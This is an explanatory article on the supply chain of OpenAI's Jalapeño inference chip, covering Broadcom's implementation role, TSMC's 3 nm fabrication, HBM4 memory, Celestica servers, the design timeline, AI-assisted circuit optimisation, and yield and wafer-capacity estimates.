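# The supply chain of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip: TSMC fabrication and Celestica servers

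## What Jalapeño is and which company does what

Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI designed to run large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 24 June 2026 together with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company that helps other firms turn their designs into working chips. It is OpenAI's first chip and the first of a planned series. At launch, the chip existed only as engineering samples, which are early copies for testing. OpenAI was running one of its coding models on these samples in the laboratory, and it planned to start deploying the chip in data centers by the end of 2026.

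Jalapeño is designed for inference, the process by which a finished language model answers questions. Every ChatGPT reply is produced this way. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts during training using thousands of chips. During inference, the model uses those weights to produce its answer. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), inference has distinct phases that strain different parts of the hardware. While the system reads the user's prompt ("prefill"), it is limited mostly by how much arithmetic it can do. While it writes the reply ("decode"), one word or fragment of a word at a time, it is limited mostly by how fast it can fetch data from memory, which is why memory is so important in this supply chain.

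An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia sells to many buyers. Jalapeño is a custom accelerator, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), meaning that one customer, OpenAI, had it made for its own purpose. Broadcom calls the custom accelerators it builds with customers XPUs. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, said in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that the company has no plans to offer Jalapeño to anyone else because its own need is so large.

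Jalapeño is custom mainly in that it is made for OpenAI, not in the software it can run. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, reject the common description of the chip as specialized for OpenAI's own models. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, saw it also run models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in OpenAI's laboratory.

The supply chain also includes a foundry and a contract manufacturer. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. A contract manufacturer works at a later stage, designing or building electronic systems that another company sells or uses under its own name. This division of labor is common in the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop AI chips with experienced design partners and then have foundries make them (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name*).

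### The chain from design to data center

OpenAI first decides how much computing power and memory the chip should have and how data should move between its parts, based on its knowledge of its own models and products. It then gives Broadcom a logical design, which describes what the circuits must do.

Broadcom turns that description into a physical layout that a factory can make, a job the companies call silicon implementation. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI handled the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, notably of connectivity. The finished layout then goes to the foundry, a step called tape-out, which the partners reportedly reached in nine months. Broadcom also supplies the network switches that link the chips in their racks.

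The foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. It receives the layout and makes many copies of it on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Each copy is cut from the wafer and is called a die.

A compute die has far too little memory to hold the weights of a large model, so memory makers supply separate chips that are stacked beside it. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the 2026 generation of this high-bandwidth memory. The die and the memory come from different factories and are joined on one base in a step called packaging. Each Jalapeño package combines the compute die with six HBM4 stacks, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026), which takes the number from the trade site Tom's Hardware.

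Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, mounts the packaged chips on circuit boards and builds the boards into servers and racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data center. Only OpenAI will use these systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Data center operators house the racks and supply electricity and cooling. At the launch, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, mentioned Microsoft and unnamed "other partners." Once the racks are running, OpenAI serves its models from them.

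### How well each role is documented

OpenAI has publicly described its own role and those of Broadcom and Celestica. Information about the silicon and memory, the two inputs in shortest supply, comes mostly from press reports.

| Role | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logical design | OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement |
| Silicon implementation, network switches | Broadcom | OpenAI's announcement, with a statement by Hock Tan |
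| Fabrication of the die | TSMC | Press reports and technical analysts |
| HBM4 memory | Samsung, reportedly | Korean press, as relayed by TrendForce |
| Boards, racks and systems | Celestica | OpenAI's announcement |
| Data centers | Microsoft and others | Hock Tan's statement at the launch |

OpenAI did not mention TSMC in its June announcement or its August post on the first test results. When its engineers presented the chip in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, they thanked Broadcom and Celestica, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

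The closest thing to confirmation that TSMC makes the chip is a sentence in the Reuters launch story. Reuters wrote that OpenAI's engineers needed roughly nine months to complete the design before the company sent it to TSMC for manufacturing, in part because they used AI, and attributed the sentence to OpenAI. The attribution may cover the whole sentence, including TSMC's role, or only the part about time and AI. Nusca states without qualification that TSMC manufactures the chip, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* qualifies the claim with "reportedly".

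TSMC has been no more explicit. Nobody mentioned OpenAI, Broadcom or Jalapeño in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held three weeks after the launch. When an analyst asked about demand for GPUs, other accelerators and central processors, the chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that "all of them are in TSMC". That description fits Jalapeño, but also nearly every other advanced AI chip. Wei also spoke repeatedly of planning factories with "customers' customers", which would include OpenAI if Broadcom is TSMC's direct customer for this chip.

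Broadcom's reliance on TSMC also suggests that TSMC makes Jalapeño. About 95% of the wafers Broadcom used in its 2025 fiscal year came from TSMC, according to a summary of its annual report on the website Medici List. But Tan named no foundry for Jalapeño in his prepared remarks to investors in September 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He did report that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during its third fiscal quarter, so Broadcom delivers the chip as well as helping to design it. This may be why Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls Jalapeño "Broadcom-made", though the phrase is misleading about who fabricates the chip.

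Together, this evidence leaves little doubt that TSMC makes the die. The manufacturing process is a little less certain and is best described as "reportedly 3 nm." TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* and Tom's Hardware both identify it as TSMC's 3-nanometer process. TechInsights is best known for taking chips apart, but this article is a commentary on OpenAI's conference talk and patents, with no measurements of the silicon. Wei's remark and Broadcom's 95% don't identify the process either, since TSMC runs several advanced processes at the same time.

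Press reports name Samsung as the memory supplier. Before the launch, *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* relayed a press account, based on industry sources, that Samsung would provide the HBM4 and that TSMC would start manufacturing in the third quarter. Two Korean outlets repeated the Samsung claim in August, saying only that the company "is believed" to be the supplier. Tan told Reuters that both SK Hynix and Samsung supply Broadcom with memory, so Jalapeño's memory could come from one or both. He also said that memory costs hold down Broadcom's profit margin on custom chips, which suggests that Broadcom buys the memory and sells it as part of the finished product.

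Samsung also runs a foundry, which has caused some confusion. In September the head of OpenAI's Korean office said OpenAI was making progress with Samsung on producing and researching OpenAI's next-generation chips, but did not specify Samsung's role. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) relays a Korean outlet's warning against reading this as a manufacturing order. The remark concerned Jalapeño's successors, and the same article identifies TSMC as Jalapeño's manufacturer.

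### The chip in numbers

OpenAI published the chip's main specifications at Hot Chips. It rates the chip at 700 watts, which is the power the package may draw under sustained load and the heat the cooling must remove. In OpenAI's tests, the chip drew no more than 550 watts. OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which are rated at 1,200 and 1,400 watts.

Each package holds 216 gibibytes (about 232 billion bytes) of HBM4, according to ServeTheHome, though most of the press writes 216 GB. The processor can read this memory at 15.4 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second, enough to read all of it about 66 times a second. This bandwidth matters in decode, when the system fetches the model's weights repeatedly as it generates text. Tom's Hardware estimates that a model with a trillion four-bit parameters has about half a terabyte of weights. Such a model needs at least three Jalapeño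 chips to hold it, and many more to answer quickly.

Jalapeño's headline arithmetic speed is 13.4 petaflops in a number format called MXFP4. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second on numbers that can have fractional parts. MXFP4 stores each number in four bits, and small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and a chip can process them faster. With eight-bit numbers, Jalapeño reaches 3.4 petaflops, about a quarter as much. Tom's Hardware finds the raw figures unremarkable next to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which reaches 15 petaflops in a comparable four-bit format, though at twice the rated power. OpenAI argues that its chip wastes less of its capacity waiting for data.

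One chip cannot hold a large model, so the design includes the network that connects the chips. Up to 128 chips form a local domain, the group with the fastest links, in which each chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with the others. Sixteen domains make a system of 2,048 chips, across which each chip can exchange 200 gigabytes per second. The links use Ethernet, the standard used in office networks, and run through Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches. A full system offers 27 exaflops (27,000 petaflops) in MXFP4 and more than 440,000 gigabytes of memory. At the rated 700 watts per chip, the accelerators would draw about 90 kilowatts in one local domain and about 1.4 megawatts in a full system, not counting the other processors, the switches and the cooling.

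### Why OpenAI wanted its own chip

Cost is the most often cited motive. OpenAI has run ChatGPT largely on Nvidia's hardware and, according to HotHardware, pays a premium on every query. Tan told investors that a chip like Jalapeño can do the work at half the cost of a GPU. He gave no prices to support this, and as the seller he has an interest in the comparison.

Power is a related reason, because a data center has a fixed supply of electricity. A chip that does more work per watt lets OpenAI serve more people from the same site, so in its August tests OpenAI compared chips by work per watt instead of work per chip.

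Jalapeño makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but OpenAI still relies on many of the factories that supply Nvidia. AI companies struggle to get enough computing capacity, and having its own chip gives OpenAI an alternative to waiting for Nvidia's. TechInsights adds that the chip gives OpenAI leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. However, TrendForce notes, citing Tom's Hardware, that Jalapeño competes with Nvidia's own products for TSMC's advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity.

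OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, and it has said that it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other partners widely, for both training and inference. OpenAI has an agreement for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, but Ho still listed Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips, alongside Jalapeño as parts of the computing capacity OpenAI will need.

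## How Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a manufacturable chip

To make a chip, TSMC needs a file that gives, layer by layer, the shape and position of each of the chip's many billions of transistors and wires. OpenAI and Broadcom shared the work of turning the architecture, which is only an overall plan, into this file.

### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers start by writing the chip's logic as code, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). Registers are small stores that hold values between ticks of the chip's clock. RTL code specifies which values move between registers at each tick and what arithmetic happens on the way. One line might describe a circuit that multiplies the numbers in two registers and puts the product in a third register one tick later. Most teams write RTL in SystemVerilog, a programming language for hardware. OpenAI also used XLS, according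 to ServeTheHome. XLS is an open-source toolkit that began at Google. It generates much of the tick-by-tick detail from an engineer's description of what a circuit should compute.

Engineers verify the code while it is being written. They can't patch a mistake in finished silicon as they could in software, and a serious one can force a company to pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers. Testing every possible input works only for small circuits. A computer can try all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) pairs of inputs to a multiplier for 16-bit numbers, but with 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs (about 18 billion billion), too many to test. For larger circuits, engineers simulate the chip on selected and random inputs, and they use software that can prove that two versions of a circuit always give the same result. Eventually the team stops changing the code, a point called the RTL freeze.

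Physical design turns the code into a physical layout. Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, choosing from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits designed for the foundry's process. Engineers then place the cells on the die, wire them together and distribute power and the clock signal. Timing is the hard part. If the clock ticks two billion times a second, a signal has half a billionth of a second to leave one register, pass through the gates and reach the next register. A slower path produces wrong answers when the chip runs at full speed, so engineers move cells, shorten wires or go back to the RTL until every path is fast enough.

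Some parts of the chip don't start as new RTL. Chip designers usually license the circuits that send data off the die as finished blocks, which the industry calls IP (for intellectual property), and fit the rest of the layout around them. These circuits are partly analog, so they have to work with real voltages on imperfect wires. For a network link, a SerDes (serializer-deserializer) combines many slow signals into one fast one, and another SerDes separates them at the far end. A memory interface carries data between the die and its HBM4 stacks.

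Before tape-out, the team checks the complete layout against the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires, and confirms that it still matches the verified logic. The foundry then adjusts the shapes in the layout to compensate for distortions in printing and makes the masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer onto the wafer.

### Which company did which step

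OpenAI has described how it divided the work with Broadcom only broadly, crediting Broadcom with silicon implementation. The term usually covers the physical design, the ready-made blocks and the final checks. OpenAI's engineers gave more detail about their own share at Hot Chips, where they described repeatedly measuring, verifying and changing the design, using results from simulated AI workloads, verification and physical design. This suggests that layout work began on early versions of the code, well before it was frozen.

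The form in which OpenAI handed its design to Broadcom is not public. Some customers give their partner RTL, while others translate the RTL into gates first. OpenAI can evidently do that translation, at least as a trial, because it has published circuit areas measured after it. Neither company has said who supplied the SerDes and the HBM4 interface. Broadcom probably did, since it develops both kinds of circuit and connectivity was the only Broadcom contribution that Axios singled out.

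Accounts differ on how important Broadcom was. Axios wrote that OpenAI developed the chip "with some help from Broadcom," whereas TechInsights describes it as a joint development, and Tan spoke of "co-developing" the silicon. The joint description seems fairer. OpenAI's choices determine what Jalapeño is good at, but making a very large die run at its intended speed is mostly implementation work.

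### Why OpenAI hired Broadcom

OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers in October 2024, according to a Reuters report relayed in *OpenAI is creating its own in-house chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (Seipel, 2024). Some had worked on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) accelerators. OpenAI had also considered building its own factories but gave up the idea because of the cost and time. Twenty experienced engineers can define an architecture and start on the RTL, but they are too few to also lay out a huge die on an advanced process and develop all its interfaces, which usually takes hundreds of engineers.

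Richard Ho, the team's leader, helped build several generations of Google's TPU and had earlier co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's speaker biography *Richard Ho*. Broadcom was Google's implementation partner on the TPU, so Ho came from a program that divided the work in much the same way.

The most obvious saving in design work comes from Broadcom's stock of reusable circuits. A SerDes depends on the electrical behavior of the transistors, so its designers have to rework it for each new manufacturing process and test it in real silicon. Broadcom can spread that cost over its own network switches and several customers' accelerators, whereas OpenAI would have had to bear it for one chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* reports that Broadcom also reuses much of its ordinary logic from one custom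 design to another.

Experience with the foundry also matters, because a layout can satisfy all of TSMC's design rules and still give a poor yield. Engineers who have already taped out chips on a process have learned things about what works that the rules don't cover. Packaging also limits the layout. The memory interfaces have to sit along the edges of the die next to the HBM4 stacks, and power has to enter through the package at the right places, so engineers have to plan the die and the package together.

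Broadcom also has standing orders at TSMC, where a newcomer with a single chip would have little bargaining power. Usually, the design partner orders the wafers in its own name, arranges packaging and testing, and sells finished chips to the customer, an arrangement the industry calls turnkey. Some customers instead deal with the foundry directly and pay the partner only for design work. OpenAI and Broadcom have not said which arrangement covers Jalapeño. Tan's statement that Broadcom shipped the chip in its third fiscal quarter suggests a turnkey arrangement, with Broadcom ordering the wafers. The Reuters launch story described OpenAI as sending the design to TSMC, but that is common shorthand and weak evidence of who placed the order.

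### Did the design take nine months?

OpenAI announced that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance ASIC on an advanced process. In a summary line of the same announcement, OpenAI described this as going "from design to production", which is misleading because tape-out comes before the foundry makes any wafers. About half a year after tape-out, Jalapeño still existed only as engineering samples.

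The nine-month claim depends on what counts as initial design. ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips talk describes the nine months as running from the initial RTL to tape-out. OpenAI's timeline at the talk put the architecture concept in late 2024, the RTL freeze at an unspecified point in 2025 and the tape-out in late 2025. Nine months before tape-out would be early 2025, so OpenAI seems to have counted from when engineers began writing the chip's RTL code, leaving out the months they spent deciding what to build.

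SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months because it starts earlier, with the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's dates, since both counts end at the same tape-out. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, a podcast interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) mentioned hearing figures of 16, 19 and nine months. Nineteen months would put the start in the spring of 2024, but Lorica did not say where the number came from. The podcast's written introduction is worded more carefully than OpenAI's announcement, crediting AI with helping to compress "parts of the development cycle to nine months."

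| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring for the chip team | Mid-2024 | 16 months | SemiAnalysis |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year | OpenAI's timeline, in ServeTheHome |
| Initial RTL | Early 2025 | 9 months | OpenAI, with the starting point from ServeTheHome |

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading accelerator. Tom's Hardware gives a similar 1.5 to 2 years as the typical time to design an ASIC from scratch, and slower projects can take about three years. Jalapeño took roughly 12 months from concept to tape-out, a third to a half less than Futurum Group's range. Comparing OpenAI's nine months with that range exaggerates the gain, because the range starts at the concept. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, credits OpenAI with cutting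 typical timelines in half, which is the most that the concept-to-tape-out dates support.

The 16-month count has the opposite bias because it includes recruiting, which a company with an established chip team would not have to do. It is still under 18 months, so Jalapeño was quick by any of these measures. It is much harder to judge whether it set a record, because companies rarely publish when a design started and don't agree on what counts as the start.

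### What AI contributed, and what Broadcom's blocks may explain

OpenAI attributed the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's implementation expertise, and its own AI models, which accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process." It did not say how much time each saved.

On a podcast in October 2025, around the time of the tape-out, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said OpenAI's models had found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. These included "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimized, according to Briefly's summary, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*.

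The later figures are more modest, with one exception. At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported that its matrix unit, which does the large grids of multiplications in a language model, had 10% less area than a human baseline. OpenAI also reported a 56% gain on a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. ServeTheHome lists that gain under power, performance and area, the three standard measures of a circuit, but does not specify which of them improved.

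In November 2026 OpenAI published a fuller account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) that OpenAI's engineers had used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the design since early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder saved about the same area but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimated the total saving at 10% of the standard-cell area in the matrix unit and 13% in the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers. It confirmed the improvements by testing the silicon.

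These gains are useful because space saved in one circuit leaves room for more computing elsewhere on the die. But the percentages apply only to the standard cells in two units. The die also holds memory, an internal network and interfaces, so the saving over the whole chip must be smaller.

A smaller multiplier does not make a chip arrive sooner, and there is less evidence that AI sped up the work. OpenAI says that AI let the team explore more implementations and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Its engineers said at Hot Chips that they made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze. Late changes are normally risky because the team has to verify the design again, so accepting them suggests that verification had become fast. OpenAI has not published how many weeks AI saved at any step.

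Arithmetic circuits are probably the easiest part of a chip for AI to help design. A model can propose a new version of a multiplier, one program can check that it still gives the right answers, and another can measure its area and delay. Because this feedback is quick and clear, the model can try many versions. An analog circuit such as a SerDes is much harder to judge without building it.

Reuse may explain much of the schedule instead. If Broadcom supplied interfaces it had already tested in silicon, nobody had to design them during the nine months. The chip's layout may also have helped, because engineers can lay out a repeated block once and copy it across the die, whether or not AI helped design it. Tom's Hardware saw regular columns of repeated blocks in a photograph of the wafer and thought they resembled Broadcom's style of accelerator, but cautioned that the image was too unclear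 to be certain.

SemiAnalysis takes the short timeline as a sign that AI is accelerating chip design. It also credits OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and strong team. The timeline alone doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI, these other factors or Broadcom's help.

OpenAI's later work with AMD is better evidence that AI can save time, because it concerns AMD's own designs rather than a chip that Broadcom implemented. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily, and improved their combined power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI estimates that this was about a year's normal progress in less than five months, according to 凤凰网. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently taped out. The results cover only selected blocks, and the gains on blocks of a future AMD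 processor were in single digits.

The models available for Jalapeño's successors are far stronger than GPT-4o. In OpenAI's tests on PicoRV32, a small open-source processor core, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at improving an existing design. Models scored higher still when they wrote a core from a specification, but in that test they could leave out features a real product might need, such as performance counters.

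OpenAI is also trying to use AI for more than rewriting circuits. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was working with Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, on a specialized model that would operate that software. Engineers use such tools for verification and physical design as well as RTL, so the model could eventually do some of the implementation work that OpenAI hired Broadcom to do.

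## How TSMC makes the silicon

TSMC starts with a blank wafer of very pure silicon, 300 mm across and less than a millimeter thick, and builds dozens of copies of the die on it at once, layer by layer. The "3 nm" in the process name labels a generation of technology and doesn't correspond to any dimension on the chip. SemiAnalysis, which is more specific than other sources, reports that Jalapeño's main die uses N3P, a refined version of the 3 nm process.

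### From blank wafer to tested die

To pattern each layer, the factory, or fab, first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. For the finest layers, roughly 20 of them, a machine called a scanner then bounces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light off the layer's mask and onto the film, shrinking the pattern to a quarter of its size. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, less than a tenth of that used in older scanners, so it can print much finer lines. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The fab prints the remaining layers with the older, cheaper scanners.

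A chemical bath then washes away part of the film, leaving the pattern as a stencil. Next, an electrically charged gas etches away the material that the stencil leaves bare. Other machines deposit new material, sometimes only a few atoms thick, or fire atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab polishes the surface flat, coats it again and starts on the next layer.

The lowest layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip's logic gates. Above them, more than a dozen layers of metal wiring connect the transistors, with the finest wires at the bottom and thick ones for power at the top.

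Once the wiring is complete, technicians test every die before the wafer is cut. A probe with thousands of fine contacts touches the die, supplies power and runs test patterns that engineers prepared during the design. The results show which dies work, which parts of an imperfect die have failed, and how much power each die draws. Jalapeño has to stay within 700 watts, so a die that leaks too much current can fail the test even if all its logic is correct. A bad die missed at this stage will waste the expensive memory mounted beside it.

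### How long it takes, and when someone has to order

TSMC doesn't publish how long a 3 nm wafer spends in the fab. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days for each layer that needs a mask. A process of this generation has about 80 such layers, so a wafer would take roughly three to four months.

Jalapeño's history is consistent with that. SemiAnalysis dates the tape-out to November 2025 and wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had worked with actual silicon for only three months. That would put the first chips in the laboratory around the end of May, six months after tape-out, which allows time to make the masks, fabricate the wafers and package the dies.

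OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips is harder to reconcile with this. According to ServeTheHome, it shows the chip running Codex, OpenAI's coding system, in early 2026, which would have required much faster fabrication. That is possible, because fabs can move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue. The compute die may also have gone to TSMC earlier, since SemiAnalysis specifies that its November date refers to the design of the whole package. The only firm date is 24 June, when OpenAI announced that samples were working.

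Because of this lead time, someone has to commit to wafers long before the chips are needed. Packaging and assembly take more weeks after the fab finishes. For racks to be running at the end of December 2026, their wafers had to enter the fab by about midsummer, when OpenAI had just announced its first samples. Chip companies often start wafers before they finish testing the design, accepting that they may have to scrap them if they find a serious fault.

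SemiAnalysis based its results on the first version of the silicon, A0. By late August, a revised version, B0, was already in the fab, with changes that improve performance per watt by roughly 25%. By convention, a new letter usually means that the designers changed the transistors and not only the wiring, so TSMC needs new masks and has to build the wafers from the first layer again. SemiAnalysis attributes the chip's published speed of 13.4 petaflops to B0. If that is right, OpenAI published a specification for silicon that TSMC had not finished making.

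Fab capacity has to be planned even earlier. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that it takes more than five years to develop a leading-edge technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Even adding a fab for an existing process takes well over a year. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that a 3 nm plant announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028. Jalapeño chips delivered in 2027 will therefore have to come from capacity TSMC had already planned.

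### How large the die is

A scanner exposes one small rectangle of the wafer at a time, then moves to the next one and repeats the pattern. The rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², because the optics can't keep a larger image sharp. Engineers call this maximum, which also limits the size of an ordinary die, the reticle limit, after another word for the mask.

Jalapeño's compute die is close to the reticle limit. OpenAI has not published the die's dimensions, but Tom's Hardware estimated them from a photograph of the package, using the memory stacks beside the die for scale. It got 25.46 by 33 mm, or about 840 square millimeters. The photograph was poor, and a 2% error in the assumed dimensions of the memory stacks would change the estimated area by about 4%, or 34 square millimeters. SemiAnalysis also describes the die as reticle-sized.

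The package also contains a smaller die for input and output. Tom's Hardware guessed the die's purpose from the photograph, which also shows two blank pieces of silicon that only provide structural support. SemiAnalysis confirms the guess and says the die is made on N3E, a slightly older version of the 3 nm process. It has 32 network lanes, 24 for the local domain and eight for links between domains, and a connection to the host processor. Moving these circuits off the main die leaves more of its limited area for computing, but each package then needs silicon from two sets of wafers, both from TSMC's 3 nm family.

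OpenAI could have split the compute die into smaller pieces too, as AMD does with its accelerators. Tom's Hardware suggests that the designers chose one large die to reduce delays, since signals take longer to travel between pieces of silicon than within one.

SemiAnalysis says that a single compute die in Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, is similar in size to Jalapeño's and uses the same process, but reaches 17.5 petaflops in a comparable four-bit format, about 30% more than Jalapeño. Each Rubin compute die draws 900 to 1,150 watts to do so. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for limited electricity, and it gets less peak arithmetic performance from each scarce wafer than Nvidia does.

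### How many working dies a wafer gives

OpenAI, Broadcom and TSMC have not published Jalapeño's yield, so the figures below are estimates from standard formulas and assumed defect rates.

A common formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 858 square millimeters, the first term is 82.4 and the second is 22.8, which leaves about 60 candidates. Tom's Hardware's figure of 840 square millimeters gives 61, so the uncertainty about the die's size barely changes the count. The real number can differ by a few, depending on how engineers position the grid of dies on the wafer.

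Some of those 60 will have defects. A speck of dust or a flaw in one of the layers can break a wire or disable a transistor. If defects fall at random, the probability that a die has none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. At D = 0.1, a phone chip of one square centimeter has a 90% chance of having no defects. Jalapeño's die covers 8.58 square centimeters, so it averages 0.858 defects and has a 42% chance of having none. That would yield about 25 defect-free dies per wafer.

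To avoid throwing away the other 35, engineers can include more cores than the finished chip needs and switch off any that fail the wafer test. This works because an accelerator consists largely of identical cores. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built this kind of repair into Jalapeño for both its cores and its memory channels, the separate paths between the die and its memory. A defect in a shared part of the die, such as the circuits that distribute the clock signal, can still make the whole die unusable.

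OpenAI has not disclosed how many defective cores Jalapeño can tolerate. Suppose, for illustration, that cores make up 80% of the die and that a defect anywhere else ruins it. If a die can tolerate one defect in its cores, the yield becomes exp(−AD) × (1 + 0.8AD). The 0.8AD term accounts for dies whose only defect is in a core. If a die can tolerate two such defects, the sum in brackets also includes (0.8AD)²/2.

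| Assumed defects per square cm | Perfect dies | Usable dies, one core defect tolerated | Usable dies, two tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39 (65%) | 52 (87%) | 55 (91%) |
| 0.1 | 25 (42%) | 43 (72%) | 49 (81%) |
| 0.2 | 11 (18%) | 26 (43%) | 36 (60%) |

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a plausible value for a mature process, tolerating a single core defect raises the number of usable dies from 25 to 43 without using more wafers. The relative gain grows with defect density, and at 0.2 defects per square centimeter the number of usable dies more than doubles.

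The simple exponential probably underestimates yield slightly for a die this large, because real defects tend to cluster. Several often land on the same die and leave its neighbors intact. Murphy's model, an older alternative that allows for variation across wafers, gives 45% perfect dies at 0.1 defects instead of 42%. However, the estimate doesn't subtract dies that work but are too slow or use too much power, or those that fail during packaging.

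### TSMC's 3 nm capacity in late 2026

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). TSMC does not publish this figure. If it is about right, 1,000 wafers a month would be around 0.6% of the total. At 43 usable dies per wafer, they would give OpenAI 43,000 compute dies a month. Jalapeño could therefore become a substantial product with a small share of TSMC's 3 nm output, though other customers also want that capacity.

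The 3 nm process also brings in a growing share of TSMC's wafer revenue. Its share rose from 30% in the second quarter to 33% in the third, according to TSMC's earnings calls, while that of the older 5 nm process fell from 33% to 28%. TSMC doesn't report how much of each process's capacity is in use, but it is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, which would make little sense if it had idle 3 nm machines.

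AI accelerators are only part of the demand for 3 nm wafers. In its summary of TSMC's first-quarter call, AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* also lists smartphones, cars, connected devices and the base dies of high-bandwidth memory. A base die is the logic chip at the bottom of a memory stack, so some of the memory that accelerators need also uses 3 nm wafers.

On the July call, Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "so big". When an analyst asked whether chips would still be short at the end of 2027, he would not guarantee an answer but expected demand to remain very strong until about 2029 or 2030. In October, he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). Suppliers have an interest in talking up demand,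 but TSMC is also spending to meet it. In July it raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept to the higher range.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, Wei explained on a call in October, according to 张's transcript, *台积电法说会*. But it is building new 3 nm fabs several years after that process entered production. It is also getting more wafers out of existing plants and sharing equipment between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. Phone makers could free up some 3 nm capacity by moving their newest chips to TSMC's 2 nm process, whose annual capacity should more than double in 2027. TSMC evidently doesn't expect this to be enough, since it added another 3 nm fab to its plans on the same call.

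The supply of chipmaking tools may limit how quickly TSMC can expand. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks. In October he acknowledged that supply was tight, though TSMC had arranged its purchases well in advance.

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC has to decide how to divide its supply among customers because it is not raising prices enough to bring demand down to match supply. Wei rejected that approach in July, saying customers would not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. TechNode reported that 3 nm prices would probably rise by about 15% in the second half of 2026, which is too little to discourage a company that is short of accelerators.

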